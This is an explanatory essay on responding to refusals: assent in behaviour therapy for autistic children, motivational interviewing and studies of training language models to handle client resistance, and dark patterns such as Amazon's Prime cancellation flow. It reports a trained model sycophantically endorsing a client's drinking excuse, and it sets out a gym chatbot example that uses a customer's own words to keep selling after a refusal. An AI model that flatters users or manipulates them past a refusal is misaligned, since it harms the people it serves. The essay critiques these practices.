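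In their first experiment, Carr and Durand looked for the situations in which the children misbehaved. They found that it mattered when adults paid the children little attention and when the task was difficult. In the second, they used these results to decide what to teach each of four children with developmental disabilities. The children learned to ask aloud for attention, for help or for both, and adults responded to the requests. Behaviour problems fell in all four children.

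Carr and Durand explained some misbehaviour as nonverbal communication. If hitting and asking for help have the same effect, strengthening one should weaken the other. In *Functional communication training to reduce challenging behavior*, Durand and Carr later used the same method with three students who misbehaved at least partly to escape schoolwork. One of them also misbehaved for attention.

These studies were small, but their design supports the main lesson of functional analysis, that the same behaviour can have different causes and so need different responses. A child who finds the worksheet too hard can learn to say "help me", and a child who wants company can learn to say "come and look". Neither phrase helps a child who objects to doing the worksheet at all. That child needs a way to say no, because getting help still means doing the worksheet.

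### Assent and its withdrawal

A parent or guardian usually gives legal consent for a child's therapy. Assent is the child's own willingness to take part, which the child can withdraw at any time. The ethics code for behaviour analysts defines assent as behaviour, with or without speech, that indicates willingness in someone who cannot give informed consent. The code requires researchers to obtain assent "when relevant", and *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* gives the example of a researcher unsure whether this includes her clients, whose behaviour is extremely dangerous. *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* argues that assent is always relevant.

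Someone who doesn't speak can still show assent. *Before the Potty Party*, a guide to toilet training, suggests watching whether the child walks into the bathroom and seems happy to be there, or letting the child stick a happy or sad face on a picture of it. *Ableism in Applied Behavior Analysis* lists distress, disengagement and refusal among the signs of withdrawn assent. These signs differ from person to person, so a practitioner has to learn each client's. A child who has stopped smiling may be unhappy or just concentrating.

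When a child withdraws assent, the practitioner stops pressing the demand and tries to find out what would make it acceptable. *Ableism in Applied Behavior Analysis* suggests changing the materials, the timing or the order of the tasks. For the child with the worksheet, that might mean larger print, starting after a snack or doing the easy questions first. *Affirming Neurodiversity within Applied Behavior Analysis* treats a refusal, including one expressed through challenging behaviour, as a chance for the practitioner to learn.

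Researchers have said little about how they obtain assent. *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* cites a review by Morris and colleagues of 187 behaviour-analytic studies that mentioned assent. Only 28 described the process in detail.

### Letting children leave

One way to respect withdrawal is to let the child walk out. Rajaraman and colleagues developed their enhanced choice model after an assessment of Jeffrey, a nine-year-old with anxiety and ADHD, whose behaviour escalated to an unsafe level when staff used physical guidance to stop him from escaping tasks.

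Under the new model, children could practise with the therapist, "hang out" or go home. In the hang-out space, they got toys and attention without having to do anything. They could go there at any time, even after misbehaving, and the adults agreed not to argue with a child who wanted to go home. Three children took part at a clinic and two at a school, where they could go back to class instead of going home. One child at the clinic, Allie, could not choose to go home because her mother had to drive a long way to get there.

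| Child | Age | Share of time in practice | Visits to the hang-out space | Times the child ended a session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey | 9 | 88% | 1 (3 minutes) | 4 |
| Allie | 4 | 99% | 3 (8 minutes) | No option to leave |
| Jackson | 4 | 92% | 10 (115 minutes) | 1 |
| Peter | 8 | 99% | 9 (4 minutes) | 5 |
| Hank | 9 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Three of the children showed no dangerous behaviour during treatment, and the other two, Jackson and Peter, each behaved dangerously three times. The treatment worked even though the children could leave. By the end, all five were doing nearly everything the adults asked, and their problem behaviour had stopped.

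The figures for time in practice are probably somewhat too high. At the clinic, the researchers counted everything except hanging out or leaving as practice, including choosing toys and going to the bathroom. At the school, they recorded choices only during sessions, so Peter's 99% leaves out the time after he went back to class. Practice could also be more fun than hanging out, because Peter had room to play tag in the school library during practice but not in the hang-out corner.

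The model also kept a form of extinction, and the only refusal that always worked was leaving the practice room. After problem behaviour there, therapists withheld toys and attention and repeated their instructions every five to ten seconds, without touching the child. They taught the children to ask politely for their own way, but in the last phase they granted the request immediately in only 20% of trials. In the rest, the child had to accept a "no" and usually do a task as well.

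The children also had little say over the goal. Jeffrey's was to write paragraphs for about five minutes on a topic the therapist chose, while the therapist looked at a phone. He could sometimes choose where or how to work, but the final aim was for him to follow instructions set entirely by adults.

Later studies have been small, with mixed results. Wooden describes one with three schoolboys, who spent 78.6%, 88% and 94.8% of their time practising but tended to leave more as the work got harder. Tran (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of the Enhanced Choice Model for Children*, counted only nine people who had received the treatment in earlier research, two of whom had needed changes to it.

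The published studies that Wooden reviewed involved children who could talk. Wooden then tried the model with an autistic participant who spoke very little. Aggression and disruption fell, but the participant did not complete more tasks and did not spend most of the time in treatment. Judged by compliance, the treatment failed. But the participant may have been clearly declining it, or may not have understood the options, since earlier studies had explained them in words.

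### The critics' case and the replies

Many critics of ABA object to its goals as well as its methods. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network's *For Whose Benefit?* (2021) describes ABA as an attempt to make autistic children look and act as if they were not autistic. It adds that autistic people rarely help to design these services, so others decide what the services are for.

Functional analysis doesn't answer this objection. It can show that a child pushes a worksheet away to escape it, but not whether the worksheet is worth doing. In the school part of the enhanced choice study, the therapists checked with teachers that the pupils made an acceptable amount of eye contact when asking for things. The teachers also rated the treatment, and the researchers acknowledged that future studies should ask the children's opinions too.

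In *Ethical Concerns with Applied Behavior Analysis for Autism Spectrum "Disorder"*, Wilkenfeld and McCarthy (2020) argue that a dominant form of ABA systematically violates basic principles of bioethics, and that its supposed benefits don't make up for this. Sandoval-Norton and Shkedy argue that long-term ABA is abusive. The behaviour analysts Gorycki, Ruppel and Zane (2020) dispute this in *Is long-term ABA therapy abusive*.

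Some of the concern about compliance now comes from within the field. *Affirming Neurodiversity within Applied Behavior Analysis* warns that pressing on until a child gives in may teach the child to obey adults too rigidly. Most parents would not want a child to obey any adult who made them uncomfortable, and according to the paper, there is no reason to want this for autistic children. Wooden cites a related argument that seeking assent can lower the risk of exploitation.

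The two sides also disagree about evidence of harm. In *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, Leaf and colleagues (2022) respond to Ram's claim that extinction conflicts with research on child development and can cause trauma. They reply that Ram did not explain the conflict, and that extinction only means withholding a reward that a behaviour used to produce. Asking for evidence is fair, but this definition is too broad to settle whether extinction causes harm. It covers both a parent who stops handing over sweets and a therapist who moves a child's hand, and the first could be harmless even if the second is not.

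Behaviour analysts accept that extinction can have bad effects in the short term. Rajaraman and colleagues list aggression and emotional reactions among them, and say that physical guidance may violate a client's autonomy. It is harder to tell whether extinction does lasting harm. A chart of a child's behaviour during sessions can't show this, because a child who has stopped resisting may be content or may have given up.

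Another reply is that some treatment should continue even when the child objects. *Food Selectivity in Children with Autism* reports that extinction is often a necessary part of treatment for children who reject food. In one version, the therapist keeps offering the spoon until the child takes a bite. If a child eats so little that their health is at risk, stopping at every refusal could do more harm than continuing. And if hitting always lets a child escape a lesson, the child may learn to hit more.

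*Ableism in Applied Behavior Analysis* supports a right to withdraw assent, with exceptions for safety and long-term quality of life. The paper says an exception needs an overwhelmingly compelling reason, and that practitioners should question their own assumptions first. It also treats the possible loss of teaching time as a serious concern. An ordinary worksheet would rarely justify an exception, since a teacher can try again tomorrow.

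Therapists don't always have to hold out against a refusal to stop it from growing, so the worry about rewarding bad behaviour is weaker than it first appears. *Affirming Neurodiversity within Applied Behavior Analysis* cites a review of 39 studies that treated escape behaviour without extinction. In *The Performance-based IISCA Can Inform Effective and Socially Meaningful Skill-based Treatment*, therapists responded to any dangerous behaviour by immediately giving the child what they wanted, including a break from demands, and saw little or no challenging behaviour during treatment. The children were also learning other ways to get the same things, so this doesn't show that giving in would work alone.

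### What carries over to software

None of these studies involved software, so any comparison is an analogy. Suppose the fitness assistant fills the phone's screen with a reminder that stays until the user logs a run. This is escape extinction, because swiping no longer ends the demand. The user may swipe harder and more often, as in an extinction burst, and then log a run they never took. Logged runs go up, but the developers learn nothing about why the user was refusing.

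The logic of functional analysis carries over well, and the Bayesian calculation about refusals at different hours already relied on it. The assistant can vary the activity as well as the hour. If the user dismisses runs at every hour but accepts a walk, the problem is probably running. But a functional analysis deliberately creates conditions that the person dislikes. A company shouldn't do this to its users without their agreement, and it can learn a lot by varying what it offers instead of how much it pressures them.

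Functional communication training suggests giving users better ways to refuse than a swipe, such as buttons for "not today", "too hard" and "I don't want this goal any more". Each button has to work as labelled, or people will go back to swiping. Another lesson, from the enhanced choice studies, is that staying is evidence of willingness only if leaving is easy. A company that measured satisfaction only among people who still had the app would repeat the mistake in the school figures for Peter, which left out the time after he went back to class.

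The justification for overriding a refusal carries over much less well. Assent matters in ABA because the client often can't give legal consent, and a guardian has agreed to the treatment for them. An adult using an app can consent or refuse for themselves, and the developer is not their guardian. The developer may also profit from the behaviour it encourages. The case for continuing to feed a child who refuses food therefore doesn't generally justify an app that keeps pressing an adult, although safety emergencies raise separate questions.

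Software also has less information than a therapist in the room, who can see a child grimace or put their head down on the table, often before anything more serious happens. A fitness assistant may detect only a swipe. But many of its users can explain what is wrong in a sentence, which some of the people in these studies could not do. For those users, a well-timed question can replace hours of testing, provided the assistant acts on the answer.

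## Motivational interviewing and its use in language models

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling for people who are in two minds about changing something, such as how much they drink. The counsellor listens to the person's reasons for not changing without arguing, and helps them put their own reasons for changing into words. Unlike many of the children in the behaviour-analysis studies, a counsellor's clients can usually explain why they refuse, so researchers have been able to study how the reply to an objection affects what the person says next.

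### From resistance to sustain talk and discord

Motivational interviewing grew out of an unexpected result in alcohol treatment. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) describes how the psychologist William Miller trained nine counsellors for a trial of behaviour therapy with problem drinkers. Three supervisors then ranked the counsellors by how much empathy they showed. The ranking predicted about two thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later, and a quarter of it after two years. It was a far better predictor than the version of the therapy a client received. A correlation based on nine counsellors is fragile, but later studies also found large differences between counsellors.

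Miller then spent a sabbatical in Norway, where he acted out sessions for a group of young psychologists who kept stopping him to ask why he had said what he did. He wrote down the rules he had apparently been following and published them in 1983. Addiction counsellors at the time often confronted their clients. Miller thought this backfired, because a client who is told to stop drinking will defend the drinking, and people are influenced by what they hear themselves argue. So he wanted the client to make the case for change. He and Stephen Rollnick published the first book on the method in 1991.

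Miller and Rollnick originally called a client's arguments against change "resistance", and advised counsellors to "roll with" it. A training page from the UNC School of Medicine explains that the word was a problem because it nearly always put the blame for friction on the client. A counsellor who is tired, or who wants the change more than the client does, can cause friction too.

Motivational interviewing now uses two terms, sustain talk and discord. Sustain talk is a client's arguments for leaving things as they are, such as "drinking helps me relax", and is a normal part of ambivalence. Discord is friction in the relationship between client and counsellor, as when a client asks how old the counsellor is and doubts that someone of that age could understand. The counsellor can respond to both by reflecting back what the client said and asking an open question. When there is discord, the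 counsellor may also need to apologise, for example for having lectured.

Software developers could use the same distinction. Someone who tells a fitness assistant "I'm fit enough already" is arguing against running, while someone who writes "stop nagging me" is objecting to the assistant. A better argument for running would not address that objection. In the donation study, the one remark about the persuader's pushiness was discord.

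### One objection and three replies

Suppose a man goes to a counsellor because he wants to drink less and spend Saturday mornings with his daughter instead of sleeping through them. When the counsellor asks about his weekday evenings, he says, "It's a few beers. It's the only way I switch off after work." This is sustain talk, because he has given a reason for drinking, but he hasn't said he no longer cares about Saturdays.

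A confronting counsellor might reply, "A few beers every night is a lot, and you know what that does to your liver. You need to cut down." Even if all of this is true, the man now has to give in or defend his drinking, and reactance makes it likely that he will defend it. He might say that his father drank more and lived to 85, and he could leave with better arguments for drinking than he came with.

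A counsellor who gives in might say, "Fair enough. You work hard, so let's not worry about the beers." The conversation stays pleasant, but the man came for help and the counsellor has dropped the subject at his first objection. This also implies that his drinking is harmless, which the counsellor doesn't know.

A counsellor who uses the method might say, "The beer gets the day out of your head, and it's up to you whether that changes. You also told me you hate missing Saturday mornings. How do those two fit together?" The counsellor first reflects the client's objection and affirms that the choice is his, then returns to an aim he stated himself and asks a question he can answer either way.

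He might answer, "I suppose it's really Fridays that are the problem." This is change talk, meaning any argument for change made by the client, and it points to a smaller change than the counsellor would probably have proposed. Or he might say that he has thought about it and the Saturdays matter less than he claimed, which tells the counsellor that the goal should be reconsidered. The confronting and capitulating replies would have brought out neither answer.

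Both failures occur in real consultations. *'I wouldn't push that further because I don't want to lose her'*, a study of primary care, includes a nurse who asks a woman with asthma whether she has thought about stopping smoking. The woman says that some days she wants to and some days she doesn't, and that she reaches for a cigarette when something annoys her. The nurse invites her to come back when she feels ready to talk about it. *Motivational interviewing interactions and the primary health care challenges presented by smokers* describes the opposite mistake. A man with severe anxiety wants to stop at some point, but not yet. He says how hard it was when he tried to quit, especially in the mornings, and the health professional urges him to try again with help.

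*Communication practices for delivering health behaviour change conversations in primary care*, a systematic review, found only three studies of what happens when clinicians keep pursuing a subject that a patient resists. In most of them, the patient resisted more. Weight was a partial exception. The conversation often recovered if the clinician connected weight to something that already worried the patient.

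### What happens when counsellors push

Researchers study this in detail by recording sessions, labeling every remark and counting which kinds of remark follow which. Apodaca, Jackson and colleagues (2016) used this method in *Which Individual Therapist Behaviors Elicit Client Change Talk and Sustain Talk*, with 92 college students who each had one session about their drinking. The sessions contained 29,673 remarks.

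Affirmations, in which the counsellor says something positive about the student, had the clearest benefit. Change talk followed them 40% of the time, compared with about 30% expected by chance. Sustain talk followed them 5% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Open questions and reflections led to more of both change talk and sustain talk.

When counsellors gave information or asked closed questions, students tended to talk about something else, so both change talk and sustain talk fell. A counsellor could therefore reduce sustain talk by reciting facts about alcohol, but only because the student had stopped discussing the decision. If a chatbot explains a lot and users raise few objections, they may likewise have stopped discussing the decision.

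Drage (2015), in *How does a therapist respond to resistance*, examined what happened after clients argued against change in 50 British alcohol counselling sessions. Change talk tended to follow when counsellors replied in ways that fitted motivational interviewing, but clients tended to go on arguing against change when counsellors replied in ways the method advises against. The sessions can't show what effect confrontation has, because the coders found no examples of it.

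Sequences like these don't establish causation. A client who argues back can provoke a counsellor into lecturing, so lecturing and arguing would occur together even if lecturing had no effect. Miller and Rose report signs that, in 38 alcohol sessions, change talk from clients made counsellors more likely to keep following the method. A cooperative client can therefore make a counsellor look more skilful.

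Reynolds (1998), in *Empirical studies of noncompliance to behavioral therapy*, shows how the order of remarks can mislead readers about cause. Six mothers with parenting difficulties each had six sessions with a therapist. They were more likely to be uncooperative just after the therapist was supportive than just after the therapist was directive, which seems to contradict the other findings. But therapists also tended to respond to uncooperative behaviour with support, so if a mother stayed uncooperative for several turns, supportive remarks would come before some of that behaviour without causing it. Overall, more support went with less uncooperative behaviour, and more direction went with less completed homework.

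To establish causation, researchers have to control how the counsellor behaves. Patterson and Forgatch (1985), in *Therapist Behavior as a Determinant for Client Noncompliance*, began by coding videotaped therapy sessions. Clients were more likely to be uncooperative after the therapist taught or confronted them, and less likely after the therapist supported them or encouraged them to talk.

In a second study, Patterson and Forgatch had therapists alternate between phases with and without extra teaching and confronting while working with the same client (an ABAB reversal design). Because the researchers planned the phases, the client's mood could not have prompted the therapist to confront. Clients became less cooperative when the teaching and confronting increased, and Miller and Rose report that resistance rose and fell with the therapist's style. This is good evidence that pushing causes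 resistance, although it comes from a series of single cases. The added behaviours included teaching, so a counsellor may not have to be hostile to provoke resistance.

*Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, 1993) tested the same idea in a randomised trial. The trial assigned 42 problem drinkers to a waiting list or to a two-session check-up in either a confrontational or a client-centred style. The same counsellors used both styles. According to Miller and Rose, clients in the client-centred group voiced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance.

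Drinking fell by 57% within six weeks and stayed lower for a year, but the two styles did not differ in their overall effect on it. The more counsellors confronted a client, the more that client drank a year later, with a strong correlation of 0.65. But within each style, the researchers did not randomly assign how much each client was confronted, and counsellors may have confronted the heaviest or most reluctant drinkers more. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence that confrontation causes resistance than that it causes drinking.

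The role of change talk is also less clear than the theory suggests. In this trial, clients who resisted more drank more at 6, 12 and 24 months, but the amount of change talk did not predict their drinking. The students in the study by Apodaca and colleagues showed the same pattern. In a later trial, the linguist Paul Amrhein measured the strength of clients' statements rather than their frequency. Clients whose commitment to change grew stronger during the session were more likely to stay off drugs over the following year. Objections may therefore be more informative than mild agreement, which people can offer out of politeness.

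Evidence on motivational interviewing as a whole is mostly favourable but uneven. Miller and Rose count more than 200 clinical trials by 2009. In one trial with 1,726 clients, four sessions of a treatment based on the method worked about as well as twelve sessions of either of two other treatments. Other trials found no benefit for smoking, eating disorders or drug use, and some found a benefit at some clinics but not others.

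### Training a model not to confront

To teach a chatbot to handle objections well, a developer could train it on examples of bad replies to avoid. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) tested what happens when the examples include only one kind of failure. They scored each reply from 0 to 3 on two scales.

| Score | Goal persistence | Relational attunement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drops the goal or agrees that no change is needed | Argues, warns or gives orders |
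| 1 | Drifts, with no link to the goal | Offers generic sympathy |
| 2 | Keeps the subject of change alive | Accurately reflects what the client said |
| 3 | Also opens up a concrete next step | Reflects the feeling behind it or affirms the client's freedom to choose |

A reply that scores at least 2 on both persistence and attunement counts as rolling with resistance. A confrontational reply scores high on persistence and low on attunement, and a capitulating reply does the reverse. The scales match two ways motivational interviewing might work, which Magill and colleagues distinguished in a 2018 meta-analysis. In the technical one, the counsellor draws out and reinforces change talk, while the relational one depends on empathy.

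Chen and colleagues took 452 moments of sustain talk from AnnoMI, a public collection of transcripts from demonstration counselling sessions. They kept 142 of these for testing, all on topics that did not appear in the training data. They used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Before any training, all three were much more likely to confront a client than to capitulate.

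| Model | Confronted | Capitulated | Rolled with resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 8.5% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 3% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 7% | 55% |

The researchers had the models choose words with a lot of randomness, which brings out more failures. When Qwen3-8B always picked the most likely next word, it rolled with resistance 85% of the time.

They then applied preference optimisation, which makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely. In the version they used, called direct preference optimisation, the model learns from pairs of replies to the same client. For each pair, training tries to increase

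β × [log(new ÷ old probability of the preferred reply) − log(new ÷ old probability of the rejected reply)]

The old probability is the one the model gave the reply before training. A larger β (beta) keeps the model closer to its old behaviour, because a smaller change is enough to satisfy the training objective.

In one pair, the client doesn't know where to begin. The preferred reply acknowledges how overwhelming this is and asks what feels most important. The rejected reply tells the client to set a date for quitting, ideally within two weeks, and to look into an inpatient programme. Both replies score 3 on persistence and differ only on attunement, so the pair does not reward caring less about the goal.

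A language model from a different family then compared unlabeled replies from the changed model and the original, judging persistence and attunement separately. A win rate of 0.5 means no difference from the original model.

| Change to Qwen3-8B | Persistence win rate | Attunement win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training against capitulation | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Training against both failures | 0.42 | 0.58 |
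| Training against confrontation | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Training to imitate good replies, with no rejected ones | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| A one-sentence instruction, with no training | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Training against confrontation made the model more attuned to the client but less persistent. The other two models also became less persistent, with win rates of 0.39 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.38 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's attunement rose slightly, to 0.55, while Qwen2.5's barely changed, at 0.51.

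In one test conversation, a client says they don't drink many beers in a row, only five or six over a whole evening. The original Qwen3-8B replies that this can still be binge drinking and asks how the client feels about that. After training, the model calls the remark a good point and agrees that the way someone drinks matters more than the total. The trained model is gentler, but it drops a reasonable concern and endorses the client's excuse.

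Chen and colleagues suggest that replies that push a client also pursue the goal, so making them less likely reduces persistence. After training, the share of Qwen3-8B's replies containing phrases such as "you should" fell from 31% to 22%. When the researchers lowered β from 0.5 to 0.05, the persistence win rate fell to 0.26 and attunement rose to 0.73.

Training against capitulation changed little, probably because the models rarely capitulated before it. The researchers had only 20 pairs of this kind for Qwen2.5-7B and 47 for Llama-3.1-8B, so they could easily have missed an effect.

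The one-sentence instruction told the model to reflect the client's position and respect their autonomy without arguing, while keeping the session's direction open. It raised attunement far more than any of the training did, and the small fall in persistence could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can become more attuned without becoming less persistent, and that the optimisation causes the loss of persistence.

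Their results leave this uncertain, because the plausible range for persistence with the instruction (0.37 to 0.53) overlaps the range for training against confrontation (0.35 to 0.45). The instruction may therefore have reduced persistence by a similar amount. Persistence also fell, to 0.35, when the model only imitated good replies, so it can fall without any penalty for confrontation. It still makes sense for developers to try an instruction first, since it takes little effort and gave the largest gain in attunement.

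The scores are also uncertain. Three people with counselling training rated 96 of the replies. Their agreement averaged 0.13 for persistence and 0.42 for attunement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One rater tended to score pushy replies high on persistence, which is the confusion the scale was meant to prevent. When the three compared pairs of replies, their majority verdict matched the automatic judge's on 76% of the decided pairs for persistence and 71% for attunement. This gives some support to the direction of the results but less to their exact size.

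Experienced counsellors can agree much better when they have detailed guidelines. In *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), licensed counsellors, each with over ten years of practice, rated 3,836 real replies to client resistance in online counselling in China. Their agreement on the four scales was between 0.74 and 0.77. The ratings also show that human counsellors do not set a very high standard. Only 13% of the replies strongly respected the client's autonomy, and 41% gave the conversation no useful direction.

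Li and colleagues used these ratings to train a small model that gives counsellors feedback. In an experiment with 43 counsellors, those who received it improved more at responding to resistance than those who did not. When the model is used this way, the counsellor still decides what to say to the client.

Chen and colleagues also judged each reply on its own. A counsellor may concede a point on purpose and return to it later, and someone who sees only that one reply can't tell this from giving up.

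### Newer models and simulated clients

Researchers have tested newer general models in longer conversations, but mostly with other language models playing the clients. These simulated clients tend to be too agreeable. In *Beyond Compliance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a commonly used design cooperated in 88% of its replies. They trained a more difficult client, ResistClient, on counselling conversations they had rewritten to include more resistance, and it cooperated in 61% of its replies.

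They then had several models counsel it. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.6 triggered resistance 40–45% of the time. Expert counsellors rated these models' handling of that resistance between 1.8 and 2.0 out of 3. SoulChat2.0, a model trained for counselling, scored slightly higher at 2.1.

Much of the resistance may come from the simulator rather than the model doing the counselling, since ResistClient also resisted 38% of the time when it was answering counsellors' lines from the existing conversations. The ratings are more informative, but they come from a small group of counsellors in China, and Liu and colleagues warn that people elsewhere may resist in different ways.

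*Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of simulator matters. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to play both smokers and counsellors, with 83 client profiles based on real smokers. A session counted as successful if the client committed to a next step. The ordinary simulated client had its whole profile from the start. The stricter one revealed its reasons for and against smoking only when the counsellor asked in the right way at the right stage.

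| Counsellor | Success with the ordinary client | Success with the stricter client |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately confrontational | 89% | 0% |
| Told to use motivational interviewing | 94% | 23% |
| Also given signals about the client's current state | 100% | 99% |

Even a counsellor designed to be bad succeeded in 89% of sessions with the ordinary client, so a developer who tested a chatbot this way could conclude that arguing with smokers works.

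The stricter client separates the counsellors clearly, but partly because of its rules. It must refuse or give a reason for smoking whenever the counsellor departs from the method, so the 0% follows from an assumption that confrontation fails and isn't evidence that it does. The most successful counsellor also received the signals that the simulator used to control the conversation, which a counsellor with a real client would not have.

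Simulated clients also make things up. With the same chatbot as counsellor, Zhu and colleagues found invented facts in 55% of the ordinary client's turns and 47% of the stricter client's, compared with 7% of real people's. This is a serious problem for studying objections, because an invented reason for refusing doesn't show what real smokers worry about.

Another approach is to have models replace the counsellor's lines in written or recorded conversations. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, gave ten models a detailed prompt explaining the method. In 96 practice conversations, none of the models produced behaviours the method forbids, such as confronting the client. The three best models also outscored an addiction psychiatrist on most of 34 real sessions.

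But the clients' words were fixed, so no client could object to what a model had said. The psychiatrist in the real sessions typically used 7 words at a time, while the three models used between 27 and 46. A real client might find a long, polished reflection tiring or false, and the scoring doesn't measure this, apart from a penalty for length in the overall ranking.

The prompt probably explains much of the good performance. *MIThinker* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), which also used simulated clients, tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with only a basic description of the task. It offered 0.28 reflections for every question it asked, compared with 1.28 in good human sessions and 0.34 in poor ones. When a small additional model first worked out what the client might be thinking and which technique would fit, the figure rose to 1.17. A model that can use the method may therefore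 still ask one question after another unless a developer instructs it otherwise.

### Is it just a better way to overcome resistance?

Motivational interviewing can look like a way of getting past a refusal. The counsellor has a change in mind, avoids provoking the client and encourages the client's arguments for that change. Miller and Rose describe the technical part of the method as evoking and reinforcing change talk, and behaviour analysts also use reinforcement to increase a behaviour. A client who ends up arguing for change may feel that the idea was entirely their own.

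The tests of language models support this worry because, like the donation studies, they have no category for a person who was right to refuse. Zhu and colleagues' rules count a smoker as a failure if they think it over carefully and decide to go on smoking. The persistence scale gives a score of 0 for agreeing that change is unnecessary, even when that is true.

Chen and colleagues answer that persistence is legitimate because the client chose the goal. They don't assume that their scales apply to goals a system imposes. This is a good answer for the man who wants his Saturday mornings back. He asked for help with something he finds difficult, and he probably expected to make excuses. A counsellor who reminds him of his goal is doing what he asked for, as long as he can still change his mind.

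Not everyone who receives motivational interviewing has asked for it. In the study by Apodaca and colleagues, the university required students to attend a session after an incident involving alcohol, though the counsellors made a plan for change only with students who wanted one. A counsellor can honestly tell such a student that they are free to decide whether to drink less, but not whether to attend. The student may object to being made to attend and not to drinking less, or the reverse. *Observation of client resistance* (1984), a study of 27 families in therapy, found that resistance varied with whether a family had come by itself or an agency had sent it, so a counsellor needs to know whether a client chose to come before interpreting an objection.

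In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, no one checked the clients' goals either. A language model read the first six turns of each conversation and summarised what the client had come to discuss, and the counsellor model received this summary as the session's topic. A client who came to discuss drinking had not necessarily decided to drink less. When one client said that their habits were normal for a university student, a reply that kept the conversation on change would still score higher on the scale.

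A sales conversation is a harder test. Suppose a gym's chatbot is selling personal training and a customer writes, "I can't afford it." The chatbot replies, "Money is tight right now, and this is completely your decision. You did say you wanted to feel stronger by summer. What would it be worth to you to get there?" The reply reflects the objection, affirms that the choice is the customer's and returns to the customer's stated goal. It could score 3 on both scales. But the customer has given a good reason not to buy, and the chatbot is using their own words to keep selling.

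The customer chose to work on getting stronger, but selling training sessions was the gym's goal. The argument that the client chose the goal therefore justifies persistence only towards getting stronger. A chatbot designed to help with that could suggest free home exercises, even though the gym would earn nothing from them. If it can only suggest paid sessions, it is pursuing the gym's goal.

The listening part of motivational interviewing is still useful when the goal is imposed. A university that requires students to log their runs could have its app ask what makes this difficult, reflect the answer back and offer any choices the rule allows, such as swimming instead of running. The app should not tell students that taking part is optional when the university requires it. If it keeps urging them to comply, it has to rely on the university's reasons for the rule and state them openly.

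Whether the loss of persistence from training against confrontation is an improvement depends on whose goal the model is pursuing. A model that gives up more easily may fail a smoker who wants help quitting, but the same change would be an improvement in a chatbot used to sell something to a person who has said no. A developer therefore can't decide how persistent a model should be from the wording of an objection alone.

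## Designs that work against a user's no

A gym's chatbot that keeps selling after a customer says "I can't afford it" still lets the customer close the window, but other designs make closing it harder. Dark patterns are interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, and some specifically make it harder to say no.

### Raising the cost of a refusal

People refuse something when saying no seems worth the trouble. A company that wants fewer refusals can make a better offer or make refusing more trouble.

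Some designs keep asking after a no and stop only after a yes. Suppose that people who don't want a subscription decline each offer 90% of the time, and otherwise accept because they misread it, slip or give in. After one offer, 10% of them have subscribed. After five, 41% have (1 − 0.9⁵), although none of them wants the subscription any more than before. These numbers are invented, and real people may become firmer as they get annoyed. But escape extinction has the same asymmetry, because refusing no longer ends the demand.

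Obstruction means adding unnecessary steps to put people off doing something. Each step takes time and attention and gives people another chance to get lost or interrupted. This is hardest on people who are busy or find websites difficult.

In "confirmshaming", the button for declining is worded to make people feel guilty or foolish for pressing it. Amazon used to have one that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping", although a customer might want free shipping but not a subscription. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, quote a message that the companion app Character.AI showed to people deleting their accounts. It warned that they would lose everything, including "the love that we shared". The researchers analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use, and relapse was one of the symptoms people described, so some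 people who see such a message may already have struggled to reach the point of deleting their account.

All of these designs also make the company's data less informative. Suppose 200 of a service's 1,000 subscribers no longer want it. If cancelling takes one click and 180 of them cancel, 820 subscribers remain, and about 2% of those are unwilling. If a harder process stops half of the 200 from cancelling, 900 remain, and about 11% are unwilling. Retention is 90% instead of 82% only because 80 more people are paying for something they don't want.

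### Cancelling Amazon Prime

Prime is Amazon's subscription for fast delivery, video and other services. In June 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon over how it signed people up and handled cancellations. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023) describes the cancellation process Amazon used from 2016 until about April 2023. Amazon called it "Iliad", which the FTC connects to Homer's epic about the long Trojan War.

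Joining Prime took one or two clicks. Leaving it on a computer took at least six.

| Screen | What the subscriber saw | What they had to click |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's home page | A drop-down menu with "Prime Membership" as the eleventh option in its third column | "Prime Membership" |
| Prime Central | A button that opened a menu for sharing benefits, getting a reminder before renewal or ending membership | "Manage Membership", then "End Membership" |
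| First cancellation page | A summary of the Prime services they had used, with links to deals, videos and music | "Continue to Cancel" |
| Second cancellation page | An offer to switch between monthly and annual payment, discounts for students and people on government assistance, and a warning about losing exclusive offers | "Continue to Cancel" |
| Third cancellation page | Five options: get a reminder, keep the membership, pause it, end it on the next billing date or end it now | "End Now" |

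The button labelled "End Membership" only opened the first of three cancellation pages. Anyone who then clicked on a deal, a video or a discount left the process with their membership still running. Each page offered the options to be reminded later or to keep the membership. An earlier menu also offered the reminder, so a subscriber who wanted to cancel had to pass that option four times.

Other routes were no easier. Typing "cancel membership" into Amazon's search bar brought up a link to a page whose "End Your Prime Membership" button opened the same process. On a phone, cancelling took at least eight clicks over eight pages, and people had to scroll down to find some of the buttons. People who had joined through a Fire TV device could not cancel on it.

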